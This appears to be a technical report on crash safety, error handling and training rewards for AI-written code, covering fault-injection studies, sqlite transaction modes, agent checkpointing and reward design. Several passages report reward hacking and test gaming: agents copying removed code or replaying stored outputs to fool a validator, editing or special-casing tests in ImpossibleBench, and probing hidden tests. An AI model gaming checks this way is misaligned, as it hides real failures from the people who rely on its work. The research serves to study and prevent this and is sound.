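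Catchable errors and sudden kills led to different verdicts for only five solutions, even though a program has a chance to clean up after an error but not after a kill. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the order and grouping of the writes mattered, not the error handling. In most of the programs, then, either no handler ran or the handler didn't change whether the data ended up correct. The verdicts were only about the data, so they don't show whether a program accurately reported to its caller what had happened.

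The test also raised every error before the call took effect. Mahmud and colleagues point out that they therefore didn't test how code reacts when an email is sent but the call still raises an error. Their email client accepted an idempotency key, which was stated in the prompt, but many solutions didn't use it.

Tao and colleagues' test of CatchAll is narrower, because it triggered exceptions only in individual handlers. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) intercepts requests from complete pieces of AI-written code, but checks only whether the request is correct. It also cuts off the code after the request, which would remove any handler that follows.

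Other recent experiments inject failures into the tool calls of live agents. *I-PTC* does not warn the agent that a call will fail, and *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) includes actions that take effect but whose responses are then lost. Researchers could adapt both designs to test finished code.

No published experiment seems to have measured how often AI-written code correctly handles a timeout when the call has already taken effect. No one seems to have counted how often models write retries without a limit, a delay or a stable key, or compared their retries with those of programmers given the same tasks. The necessary tools exist, since Rainmaker can delay a reply after a service has done the work, and WASABI can test retry limits and delays.

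## Killing the program midway and running it again

When an outside call fails, the code that made it usually receives an error it can handle, but no handler runs if an operator kills the program or the server loses power. After a restart, the outcome depends on what the first run had saved and how the second run deals with it.

A program is crash-safe if someone can kill it at any point and run it again, and the data still ends up correct with no work repeated. A program that isn't crash-safe can leave data half-updated, for example by taking money from one account without adding it to the other. The second run can also repeat work that the first had finished, such as issuing a refund or sending an email.

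### What a transaction can and cannot undo

A transaction is a group of database writes that take effect together or not at all. The program opens the transaction, makes its writes and commits them. If it dies before the commit, the database discards the writes. Django's *Database transactions* explains that this guarantee holds even if the program crashes. Database developers test it by causing crashes. In SQLite's tests, a child process dies at a random moment during a write, and the parent then checks that the child's changes are either complete or completely undone.

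A transaction prevents half-updated data within one database, but it doesn't prevent repeated work. If a program dies after committing but before its caller learns that it succeeded, the caller may run it again. The program therefore has to record what it has done, in the same transaction as the work, and check that record when it starts.

A transaction also can't take back a card payment or an email. Django lets developers delay an email until the transaction has committed, so that customers don't hear about orders that the database then discards. But if the program dies between the commit and the email, the email is never sent. Django deliberately has no matching feature for undoing outside actions when a transaction fails, partly because a killed process would never run the undo code.

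For `place_order`, this means saving a record before the charge, as Dropbox does, and another after it. This sketch leaves out the error handlers:

```python
if db.order_status(order_id) == "paid":
    return "confirmed"
with db.transaction():
    db.create_order_if_missing(order_id, customer.id, amount)
charge = payments.charge(customer.card, amount, key=order_id)
with db.transaction():
    db.mark_paid(order_id, charge.id)
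    db.queue_email(customer.email, "Your order is confirmed")
return "confirmed"
```

If the program dies before charging Anna, the second run charges her. If it dies just after the charge, the second run sends the same idempotency key, so she pays only once. The last transaction saves the payment and the queued email together, so a crash can't leave one saved without the other. Another program sends the queued emails. It needs idempotency keys too, because it can die after sending an email but before recording that it did.

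### A refund that depends on a database setting

Code can also survive a crash because of a setting that it never mentions. Mahmud and colleagues illustrate this with a refund function that a model wrote for an online shop. The function below works the same way:

```python
def refund_order(conn, order_id):
    customer_id, total, status = conn.execute(
        "SELECT customer_id, total, status FROM orders WHERE id = ?",
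        (order_id,)).fetchone()
    if status == "refunded":
        return
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + ? WHERE id = ?",
                 (total, customer_id))
    # the server restarts here
    conn.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = ?",
                 (order_id,))
    conn.commit()
```

The server restarts after the customer has received the credit but before the order's status changes. An operator notices the unfinished job and runs it again. For an order of 50, the result depends on how the program opened its database connection:

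| Mode | Before | After the crash | After the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 50, order refunded |
| Autocommit | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 50, order paid | Credit 100, order refunded |

The function uses `sqlite3`, Python's library for SQLite databases. According to Python's documentation, the library by default opens a transaction before a statement that inserts, updates or deletes rows. The crash then discards the unfinished refund. In autocommit mode, unless the code has opened a transaction itself, the database saves each statement's changes as soon as it runs. The credit then remains after the crash while the order still looks unrefunded, so the second run pays again.

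The function receives `conn` from its caller and doesn't check which mode the connection is in. Both modes are common, and Django uses autocommit by default.

A tester can reproduce the crash with a connection that ends the process just before a chosen call:

```python
class CrashingConnection(sqlite3.Connection):
    calls_left = 0

    def count_call(self):
        if self.calls_left == 0:
            os._exit(1)    # ends the process at once
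        self.calls_left -= 1

    def execute(self, *args):
        self.count_call()
        return super().execute(*args)

    def commit(self):
        self.count_call()
        super().commit()

def run(path, mode, calls):
    conn = sqlite3.connect(path, isolation_level=mode,
                           factory=CrashingConnection)
    conn.calls_left = calls
    refund_order(conn, "A17")

@pytest.mark.parametrize("mode", ["DEFERRED", None])  # default, autocommit
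@pytest.mark.parametrize("calls", [0, 1, 2, 3])
def test_refund_after_crash(tmp_path, mode, calls):
    path = tmp_path / "shop.db"
    create_paid_order(path, "A17", total=50)
    for limit in (calls, 100):    # the first run dies, the second finishes
        process = multiprocessing.Process(target=run, args=(path, mode, limit))
        process.start()
        process.join()
    assert credit_and_status(path, "A17") == (50, "refunded")
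```

The function makes four database calls, so the test covers four crash points in each of two modes. Seven of the eight cases pass. The only failure is in autocommit mode, when the process is killed between the two updates, so a tester who tried only the default mode would miss it.

### How Mahmud and colleagues tested 9,100 programs

Mahmud and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on code from ten models. They wrote 24 tasks that a developer might give a coding assistant. Eleven use only a database, eight combine a database with an email, file or cache, and five use only files.

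Six of the models were code models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, which the researchers ran on their own hardware. They used the other four, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, through online services. These four were mostly larger and newer, and they reasoned before answering, so the difference between the two groups has several possible causes.

Each task came in up to four versions:

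- The plain version described the task and didn't mention crashes.
- The production version added that the code would run in production.
- The explicit version asked for data that stays consistent after a crash and code that is safe to run again.
- The fourth version, for database tasks only, said that the connection was in autocommit mode.

Ten samples of each version gave 910 solutions per model and 9,100 in total.

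The harness, the program that runs the tests, first ran each solution normally and set aside any that gave a wrong result. It then crashed the working solutions just before each database statement, commit, file change or email, at up to 40 points per solution. After each crash, it ran the solution again with the same arguments in a new process and inspected the data. It did all this in both transaction modes.

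Mahmud and colleagues sorted the working solutions into three classes. Unsafe code leaves data half-updated after at least one crash in the default mode. Code that is safe by accident leaves data half-updated only in autocommit mode, and code that is safe by design doesn't do so in either mode. For eight tasks whose purpose includes finishing interrupted work, such as an import that can resume, they judged the data after the second run rather than after the crash.

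Repeated work was counted separately, so a solution can be safe by design and still send an email twice. A fully crash-safe solution must work in both modes and, after any crash, finish the job exactly once on the second run.

The harness had to correctly classify 58 reference solutions: 24 safe by design, 11 safe by accident, 22 unsafe, and one that undoes its work after an error but not after a kill. The second run came ten simulated minutes after the first, and changing the gap to one second or one hour changed none of the 2,400 verdicts for the plain version.

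### How often the code survived

With the plain prompt, 85% of the solutions worked, and 39% of those were unsafe even in the default mode. The rate depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Unsafe in default mode | Share of the rest that autocommit mode leaves half-updated |
|---|---|---|
| Database only | 8% | 70% |
| Database and an outside effect | 60% | 3% |
| Files only | 68% | – |

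The overall 39% therefore reflects the mix of tasks as much as the models. Mahmud and colleagues chose the tasks by hand to cover common backend work rather than sampling real projects. A set with more database tasks and fewer file tasks would have given a lower figure.

The low rate for database tasks is largely due to the library. Across all 19 tasks that use a database, 1,092 working solutions never left data half-updated in the default mode. In autocommit mode, 54% of them (interval 41% to 66%) still worked in normal runs but left data half-updated after a crash. For the refund task, all the working code was safe in the default mode, but 74% was safe only by accident.

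Adding a column to a table was the only database task where the library didn't help, because `sqlite3` doesn't automatically open a transaction for that kind of statement. On that task, 98% of the local models' working code was unsafe.

| Share of working code, plain prompt | Local models | API models |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in default mode | 50% (37–62%) | 26% (18–35%) |
| Repeats work on the second run | 33% | 18% |
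| Fully crash-safe | 7% | 33% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 60% of its working code fully crash-safe, and Qwen3-Coder-30B did worst, with 2%. Even for Claude Sonnet 5, the share of database code that was unsafe rose from 7% in the default mode to 31% in autocommit mode.

A function written for the default mode arguably isn't wrong just because it fails in another. If a project never changes the setting, the customer gets one refund. Python's documentation now recommends a newer setting that always keeps a transaction open, which would protect this code too. Mahmud and colleagues agree that the model isn't at fault when the prompt doesn't mention the mode, but they argue that a function that ends a transaction by calling `commit()` should also open it. Their comparison is most useful as a warning that passing a test in the default mode doesn't show whether the code would work in a project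 that uses autocommit.

### Why `with conn:` misleads reviewers

Some of the accidental safety is hard to notice when reading the code. In Python, a `with` block usually sets something up at the start and cleans up at the end, so a reviewer would probably take this for a transaction:

```python
with conn:
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers ...")
    conn.execute("UPDATE orders ...")
```

The block commits or rolls back a transaction at the end, but it never opens one. In the default mode, the first `UPDATE` opens a transaction and the block commits it. In autocommit mode, no transaction is open, and according to Python's documentation the block then does nothing, so the two updates take effect separately.

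| Style of transaction control | Share of working database code | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 42% |
| `with conn:` | 12% | 73% |
| Opens its own transaction | 19% | 0% |

People make this mistake too. On Python's bug tracker, a developer called Kodiologist (2022) described spending a long time on a program with slow writes before finding that the block hadn't started a transaction.

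The repair is to open a transaction inside the block unless the caller has already done so:

```python
with conn:
    if not conn.in_transaction:
        conn.execute("BEGIN")
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers ...")
    conn.execute("UPDATE orders ...")
```

This works in both modes that Mahmud and colleagues tested. It doesn't work with `autocommit=True`, a separate option new in Python 3.12, because the block never commits. Code that uses it has to execute `COMMIT` itself.

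### Handlers made almost no difference

In tests by Mahmud and colleagues, only five solutions got different verdicts for catchable errors and sudden kills. The harness correctly classified the reference solution that undoes its work only after an error, so the low number wasn't due to an inability to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

The result depended on the order and grouping of the writes. One model wrote a program that sends each queued email and then marks it as sent. If the program is killed between the two steps, the second run sends the email again. Reversing the steps would lose the email instead, but passing an idempotency key would have solved the problem with one extra argument.

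Killing a program while it overwrites a settings file in place can leave the file half written. The usual remedy is to write a new file and then rename it over the old one.

Counting error handlers, or measuring how well tests cover them, would therefore reveal little about these bugs. The refund function has no error handler, and a handler that rolled back after an error wouldn't run when the server restarts.

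### Testing under a less forgiving configuration

Long before coding models existed, settings affected how safely software handled crashes. *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2014) examined 11 widely used programs, including Git and PostgreSQL, and found 60 places where a crash could cause damage if the file system didn't behave as the code required.

Git, for example, adds data to some files and then renames another. If the computer crashes when only the rename has reached the disk, later commits to the repository fail. One common file-system configuration happens to save the steps in order, which Pillai and colleagues say gives developers "a false sense of security". About half of the 60 weaknesses they found could cause problems on the Linux file systems in use at the time.

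The remedy in both cases is to repeat the crash test with a setting that protects the code less. For database code, that means autocommit mode. A Django project can wrap every web request in a transaction, so a tester should also call the function from a background job, which runs outside that transaction. Django's usual test class puts every test inside a transaction that it never commits, so a crash test needs the slower `TransactionTestCase`, which does commit.

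Mahmud and colleagues measured this effect for one setting in one Python library. They expect similar results wherever a default silently protects the code, but they haven't tested this. Their unsafe rates are lower bounds, since they didn't simulate power cuts, half-written disk blocks or a second crash during recovery. SQLite's tests include failures during recovery, so the method can be extended to cover them.

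They also didn't test human programmers, whose code may rely on the same default. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Verification of Idempotence for Stateful Serverless Applications*, looked for a related bug in 27 applications built for cloud platforms that automatically rerun failed functions, and found previously unknown problems in 12. In an example based on a real online shop, a payment function crashes after charging the customer, then charges them again when it is rerun. The 12 out of 27 isn't comparable with the models' rates, because it counts applications with at least one problem, and concurrent requests were partly responsible for the problems.

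### Stating the mode, asking for safety and repairing code

Telling a model which mode its code will run in might seem enough to fix the problem. The table shows how often working database code was unsafe in autocommit mode under each prompt:

| Prompt | Local models | API models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78% | 54% |
| Says the code will run in production | 73% | 43% |
| States that the connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |
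| Asks for crash safety | 52% | 27% |

Stating the mode lowered the API models' unsafe share by 30 percentage points (interval 16 to 42). The local models' share fell by only 4 points, which could be chance, and they kept writing code that relied on a transaction even when told there wouldn't be one. A placebo note naming the default mode had about the same effect on them. Two of the API models, Gemma 4 and Flash-Lite, improved far more with the true note than with the placebo, so they were responding to the note's content.

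Asking for crash safety helped both the API models and the local models. In the default mode, across all tasks, it lowered the API models' unsafe share from 26% to 6% and nearly eliminated repeated work, which fell from 18% to 0.3%. The local models' unsafe share fell from 50% to 37%, but 29% of their working code still repeated work. The local models also produced fewer working solutions. When Mahmud and colleagues counted broken solutions as failures, the local models' gain was no longer statistically significant.

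Even with the request, the code needs to be tested in a second configuration. Only 2% of Gemma 4's working code was unsafe in the default mode, but 51% of its database code was unsafe in autocommit mode. Adding a sentence that stated the mode reduced the 51% to 2%.

An explicit request can also help a live agent acting through tools. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) found that frontier models told to act exactly once repeated a write after a lost reply in only 0.5% of cases, provided they could immediately check whether the write had taken effect.

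#### Repairing unsafe code

Mahmud and colleagues also gave each of the ten models 265 unsafe solutions, all written by the local models, and asked for repairs. They told the models in the prompt that the process could die at any point and that testing had found a problem. A repair counted only if the result was fully crash-safe in both modes.

The API models fixed 85% to 98% of the solutions in one attempt, depending on the model and the feedback, and 95% to 99% after two attempts. The local models fixed between 1% and 52% in one attempt, and the best of them reached 61% after two. Between 13% and 34% of the local models' repairs introduced a kind of failure that the original solution didn't have, compared with 0% to 7% for the API models.

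Details about the bug made little difference. Compared with telling the model only that the code was unsafe, showing it the exact crash the code failed on raised the average success rate by only 3.2 points, and giving it a static checker's diagnosis raised the rate by 4.9. The API models could evidently make this code crash-safe once someone told them that it wasn't.

This makes a repair step by a strong model seem worthwhile, but nobody measured how it affects code that is already safe. The median repair changed between 37% and 77% of the lines, depending on the model, so repairs could easily introduce new mistakes.

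Models without tools wrote all of this code, but an agent that crash-tested its code only in the default mode would also miss the second refund.

### Adding checkpoints to scientific programs

Two experiments in 2026 gave agents a harder task and more help with it. Scientific simulations can run for days on many processors, and losing one process usually stops the whole simulation. Developers have the program regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the data it needs to continue, so that it can restart from the latest one after a crash. Writing checkpointing code takes expertise because the developer has to identify everything that must be saved and find a moment when the states of all the processes are consistent.

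In *LLM Agents as Resilience Engineers for Scientific Applications*, Nguyen, Bicer and colleagues (2026) collected 16 programs that already had expert-written checkpoint code. They removed that code and asked agents to add checkpoints again, using a library that handles saving files. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5. After each attempt, an automatic validator reported what had gone wrong, and the agent could try again, up to ten attempts in total.

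The validator first checked that the program still gave the right output in a normal run. It then killed one process at a random moment between 50% and 80% of the way through a run and restarted the program. To pass, the program had to have saved a checkpoint before the kill, produce the right output after the restart, and finish much sooner than if it had started from scratch.

Agents tried to pass without solving the problem by copying the removed checkpoint code, storing the expected output and replaying it, or saving only the data that most affected the validator's comparison. Nguyen and colleagues responded by randomising the inputs and isolating the agent from earlier results and from the original code. An evaluator who lets an agent see the results of crash tests needs similar precautions.

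The agents succeeded in 41 of the 48 combinations of program and model. A combination counted as a success if at least one of three trials worked, so the success rate for a single trial could be lower.

| How the program stores the data it needs to recover | Successful combinations |
|---|---|
| In plain variables and arrays | 27 of 27 |
| Inside one larger structure or framework | 11 of 12 |
| Spread across several modules | 3 of 9 |

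Where a program kept its data mattered more than how many lines it had. When the data was spread across modules, the validator could report that a result was wrong but not which piece was missing. Agents then often guessed at the cause until they ran out of attempts.

#### Cost and comparison with expert code

The process took an average of 73 minutes per program, including failures. The average cost of an attempt ranged from about $54 with GPT-5.5 to $116 with Opus 4.7. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how long experts had needed for the same work, so they can't say how much labour the agents saved.

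In normal runs, the agents' versions usually had running times within 3% of the program without checkpoints, as did the experts' versions. After a crash, the agents' versions usually lost less than ten seconds, which was about the same as the experts' versions or less. Some lost less because they saved more often. Checkpoint sizes varied more. For Athena++, an astrophysics program, Sonnet 4.6 saved a whole data structure where the experts had selected individual fields, which made each checkpoint about 53 times as large.

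*Towards Transparent Checkpointing with AI-driven Code Generation* (Nguyen, Bicer and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment by the same team, which used six of the same programs and only Opus 4.7. The agent succeeded on all six, taking 50 minutes on average. When a run included a crash, total running time ranged from 6% shorter than with the experts' code to 3% longer. The only noticeable slowdown in normal runs was again in Athena++, which ran 15% slower because the agent's code saved a checkpoint every eight seconds.

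These tests were narrower than those Mahmud and colleagues ran. Each run had a single kill at a random time, with four processes on one machine and a program that normally finished within a few minutes. Code that fails only if the process dies while saving a checkpoint could easily pass. Repeated work is also less of a problem for a simulation, which can calculate the same step twice without harm, than for a shop, which must not charge a customer twice.

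#### Ability on request and default behaviour

The checkpoint experiments measure what agents can do when someone asks for crash safety, supplies a suitable library and reports each failed test. They don't measure what agents do by default, which can be very different. Claude Sonnet 5 made 94% to 98% of the unsafe solutions fully crash-safe in one attempt, but only 60% of the working code it wrote from the plain prompt was fully crash-safe.

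Developers therefore have reason to add a sentence to the prompt asking for crash safety. Both checkpoint experiments mentioned failures in every prompt, so a follow-up could ask agents to write a long-running simulation without mentioning them, then kill the simulation halfway and see whether it can resume.

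## Using test results as a training reward

The way developers train coding models may partly explain why the models often write crash-safe code only when asked. Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards. If the reward depends only on passing tests, it may not reflect what the code does when something fails, and it may even favour code that hides errors.

### Equal rewards for unequal handlers

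The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for a minimal unit-test reward. The reward is 0 if a test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds.

The training algorithm then compares attempts at the same task. In the method that Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LEGO-RL*, which introduces a system for training coding agents, each of the *G* attempts in a group gets an advantage:

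$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \delta}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the attempt's reward, *r̄* is the group's average reward, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at `place_order`, and four of them pass the tests. Of those four, two refund the customer when the database fails and two don't. All four get an advantage of about +1, so training reinforces both versions equally. If the model already writes the version without the refund more often, training also reinforces it more often. Once all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the task, even if half the solutions still don't refund the customer.

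A unit-test reward therefore doesn't directly favor a better error handler when no test reaches it. This follows from the formula, but it doesn't show that models trained this way handle errors badly, because they also learn from other sources. Before reinforcement learning, a model trains on a huge amount of human code, including both good and bad error handlers. Developers may also use human or model graders, who can read a handler that no test runs. Some training tasks do test error handling, and a model may apply what it learns from them to other tasks.

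Code can improve in ways that ordinary tests rarely measure. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) compared thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, though not more efficient code. Leading agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in one security benchmark. Kadam did not measure how the code handled failures.

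### When hiding an error raises the reward

Some programmers go further and argue that unit-test rewards encourage models to swallow errors. This function for the online shop shows how that could happen:

```python
def item_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        return db.fetch_value(
            "SELECT price FROM product WHERE id = ?", item_id)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("price lookup failed, using 0")
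        return 0
```

The shop's table is named `products`, so the query always fails. Any test that loads a product page would fail and expose the mistake if the handler didn't catch the error. Because it does, a test that only checks whether the page loads will pass, and every item in the shop is free. Correcting the table name would not make the function safe, because an item would still be free whenever the database connection dropped.

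Suppose that 10% of a model's drafts contain a bug that raises an exception, and that the other 90% pass their tests. The expected reward is 0.90. Now suppose the model adds a handler with a default value to every draft, and 30% of the buggy drafts pass as a result. The expected reward becomes

$$0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.93$$

The reward has gone up, but the code is worse. In 3% of drafts, the handler now keeps the tests from detecting a bug. The 90% that were already correct now return a made-up value when the database fails.

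One more test can reverse the incentive. It makes the database fail and requires the function to report an error instead of returning a price. Drafts that return the default value always fail this test, while correct drafts without a handler pass because the exception reaches the caller.

| Tests used for the reward | No handler | Handler with a default value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests only | 0.90 | 0.93 |
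| Failure test in one task out of 20 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Failure test in every task | 0.90 | 0 |

In this example, swallowing errors no longer raises the expected reward once more than about 3.2% of tasks (0.03 / 0.93) include a failure test, provided the model cannot distinguish those tasks from the others. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the same threshold applies to the share of tests that inject a failure. For example, if each task has 40 tests and only one injects a failure, a draft that swallows the error loses a fortieth of its reward. The expected reward is then about 0.907, which is still higher than 0.90, assuming that drafts with a visible bug fail every test.

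The incentive is larger when more drafts contain bugs. If 1% of drafts had one, the handler would raise the expected reward by just 0.003. But a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves, so developers have reason to train it on tasks it often fails. If half the drafts had such a bug, the handler would raise the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.65.

Other incentives work against swallowing errors. Fixing every bug would raise the reward to 1.00, which is more than an agent would earn by hiding some of them. An agent that runs its own code also needs error messages to find its bugs. The calculation shows that a unit-test reward can favour swallowed errors, but not that it usually does.

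### Complaints about models that avoid exceptions

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, complained about this habit on social media. Karpathy (2025) wrote that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", even in extremely unlikely cases, and called for better rewards when exceptions occur. He linked the habit to reinforcement learning but said he didn't know what the labs were doing during that training. In a second post, he joked about an agent that takes elaborate precautions before dividing one number by another.

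One programmer replied that models inserted fake values so that a function could never fail. Another praised a newer Claude model's defensive code, after "the bonanza of swallowed exceptions" from earlier versions.

Other programmers have given examples much like `item_price`, in which a failed lookup returns 0, which can't be told apart from a real price. They attribute the habit to training that penalises crashes and failed tests. Like Karpathy's posts, these are observations, and nobody counted how often the habit occurred or compared models trained on different rewards.

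AI companies have also written instructions against needless error handling. OpenAI's *gpt 5.3 codex*, a guide to one of its coding models, includes a prompt that forbids broad `try`/`catch` blocks and "success-shaped fallbacks". Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, written for Claude Opus 4.5, tells the model not to add error handling or fallbacks "for scenarios that can't happen". It allows checks at a program's boundaries, such as user input and external services, so `place_order` could still handle a declined card.

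These instructions suggest that the companies considered the habit common enough to address, but they don't show what caused it. Models could also have learned it from human code, since the developers of HBase and other systems swallowed errors long before coding models existed. Human or model graders may have reinforced the habit by preferring code that looks careful.

### Measurements from training runs

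No published experiment seems to have tested whether unit-test rewards cause models to swallow errors. The closest evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. It measured how often four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved from early to late in a reinforcement learning run, used `try`/`except` in short Python tasks rather than an assertion that stops the program.

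All four versions had similar rates, near the same end of the scale, so there was no sign of a large change between them. This is only weak evidence against the claim. Even the earliest version had already been through some reinforcement learning, so the habit could have formed by then. The measure also covered only the style of error handling, not whether a particular handler did harm.

The main experiment tested whether models write code in the style they believe a grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred `try`/`except` while users preferred code that stops at an error, and the other copy's documents said the opposite. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

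The researchers also did this for two unrelated style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against other authorities, including OpenAI's leadership. Later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across all three choices and 14 sets of coding tasks.

They then tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded it for passing unit tests until it learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the grader's supposed preference affected this version's use of `try`/`except` much more than the original model's. The same comparison with another model, Kimi K2.5, showed a smaller increase.

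Training on unit-test rewards can therefore make a model's error handling depend more on what it believes a grader wants, at least when the training also teaches it to cheat. A model that believed graders punish crashes might then add error handlers everywhere. But this experiment used invented documents to give models their beliefs about graders, so it doesn't show what models believe after ordinary training.

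### Passing tests that contradict the task

Models sometimes pass tests in ways that go against the purpose of the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. They told agents to follow the description, so any solution that passed must have broken that instruction.

When the researchers changed one expected value per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the altered tasks from a collection of smaller programming problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it.

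The cheating rate depended heavily on the set-up. On one set of small problems, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On a set of altered SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and report a faulty task reduced its rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, although agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

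Newer models don't always cheat less. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. But Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol had put code in its submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

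Editing a test is different from hiding an exception, and ordinary training tests rarely contradict the task. Still, if a model will break an explicit instruction in order to pass a test, it could plausibly add a handler that hides an exception when the prompt doesn't forbid it.

### Side effects of rewarding code quality

One response would be to reward good error handling directly, for example by giving a higher reward to code with fewer warnings from a static checker. Research on other kinds of code quality suggests this could go wrong. Kadam reviewed 628 studies, published up to October 2026, of methods for making AI-written code more readable, efficient or secure.

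Only 70 of the studies measured any of these qualities besides the one they aimed to improve. Among results where the intended quality improved, correctness was unchanged, mixed or worse in about a quarter and unreported in nearly three in ten. Methods that optimised a single automatic score often exploited it. Some fixes satisfied a checker but not human reviewers, and some models trained with reinforcement learning learned to write trivial code.

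Kadam also compared 66 methods on one model, Gemma 4 31B. The baseline generated several solutions and kept the one that scored best, using the same number of model calls as the method under test. Only one of the 66 methods clearly beat this baseline on its main target, about as many as would be expected by chance.

In a related experiment on several models, repeated feedback from a static checker reduced warnings, but a model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower every time. Security methods also reduced warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure.

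A reward based on warnings about error handlers could have the same effect. A rule against empty handlers would penalise `pass` but might accept `return 0`, which can be worse. A reward based on running the code with an injected failure is harder to exploit, because it depends on what happens to the customer's money and order.

### Adding failures to the reward

A reward for failure paths could work like the joint rate for evaluations. A solution gets 0 if it fails any ordinary test. Otherwise, its reward is the share of fault-injection runs that end acceptably. The table shows this reward for three versions of `place_order`, using the 12 single faults from the fault-injection tests.

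| Version | Acceptable runs | Ordinary unit-test reward | Reward with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lines, no handlers | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Three handlers | 8 of 12 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Correct after every fault | 12 of 12 | 1 | 1.00 |

The count for the four-line version assumes that the libraries raise exceptions, and that it is wrong to raise one after saving a paid order because the customer would think the order had failed. If these three versions formed a group, the ordinary reward would give each an advantage of zero. If the tests included faults, the advantages would be about −1.2, 0 and +1.2, so training would favour the versions that handle faults better.

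#### Hidden faults and varied oracles

Developers should not show the model which faults the tests will inject, because it could then write code that recognises them. They could draw a few faults at random for each task, but they should test every attempt in a group on the same ones. Otherwise, one attempt could score higher than another just because its faults were easier to handle.

The tests must accept every reasonable response, as in an evaluation, or training would penalise correct solutions. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of research on writing tests with language models, recommends rewards that improve fault detection while limiting the rejection of permitted behaviour. It also warns that a reward for one property, such as coverage, doesn't directly show that another has improved.

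Developers can also vary how a test checks the result. One test might inspect the payment and order immediately, another might inspect them after placing the same order again, and a third might inspect them after restarting the program. A handler that returns the right message but leaves the wrong data would fail at least some of these tests.

### Training another model to write the tests

A fixed set of failure tests becomes less useful as a model learns to pass it. One alternative is to train a second model to find tests that the first one fails. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, do this for ordinary programming problems:

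1. The coding model writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. The test model reads each solution and writes sets of five tests. Each test calls the function and states the expected result.
3. The system runs these calls on a reference solution. It discards calls that cause an error there, and corrects any wrong expected results.
4. The system runs the remaining tests on the coding model's solutions. The coding model earns more for passing tests, and the test model earns more for valid tests that the solutions fail.

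The system also saves tests that earlier solutions failed. The test model's reward compares how the current solution does on the saved tests and on the new ones:

$$R_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{2}V + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1}{2}\right)$$

*V* is the share of new tests that are valid, and *P*<sub>old</sub> and *P*<sub>new</sub> are the shares of saved and new tests that the solution passes. If all five new tests are valid and the solution passes 80% of the saved tests but 40% of the new ones, the test model's reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The test model wrote trivial tests when it was rewarded only for validity, and training became unstable when the reward was based only on difficulty.

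Wang and colleagues used two models because a single model that wrote both the code and the tests could earn rewards by writing easy tests for its own code. With separate models, the test model can safely read the code and look for its weaknesses. This helped the smallest coding model, which scored 72.7% on a version of HumanEval with extra tests, compared with 68.7% when the test model couldn't see the code.

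Adversarial training scored only slightly higher than training with human-written tests. Averaged over three benchmarks, the smallest model scored 57.0% with adversarial training and 56.2% with human-written tests, while the largest scored 70.7% and 70.4%.

As published, *Code-A1* can't test failure paths. Its tests only compare return values, and it discards any call that causes an error in the reference solution, even if raising an error is correct. An adapted version could let the test model choose which outside call fails and how, and then check the payments and orders. It would also need rules about which faults are possible, or the test model could earn rewards by choosing impossible ones.

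Developers could adapt ideas from other systems. *ExecCritic* (2026) rewards a test model for writing tests that distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. For failure paths, the incorrect patches could be mutants with a missing refund or a swallowed exception. *ATGen* (2025) uses an adversarially trained test writer to reward a coding model. The coding model's reward kept rising with this test writer but levelled off with an untrained one. No one seems to have published an experiment that uses tests from a trained model to train a coding model to handle failed outside calls.

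### What could go wrong with failure tests

#### Handlers that fit only the injected faults

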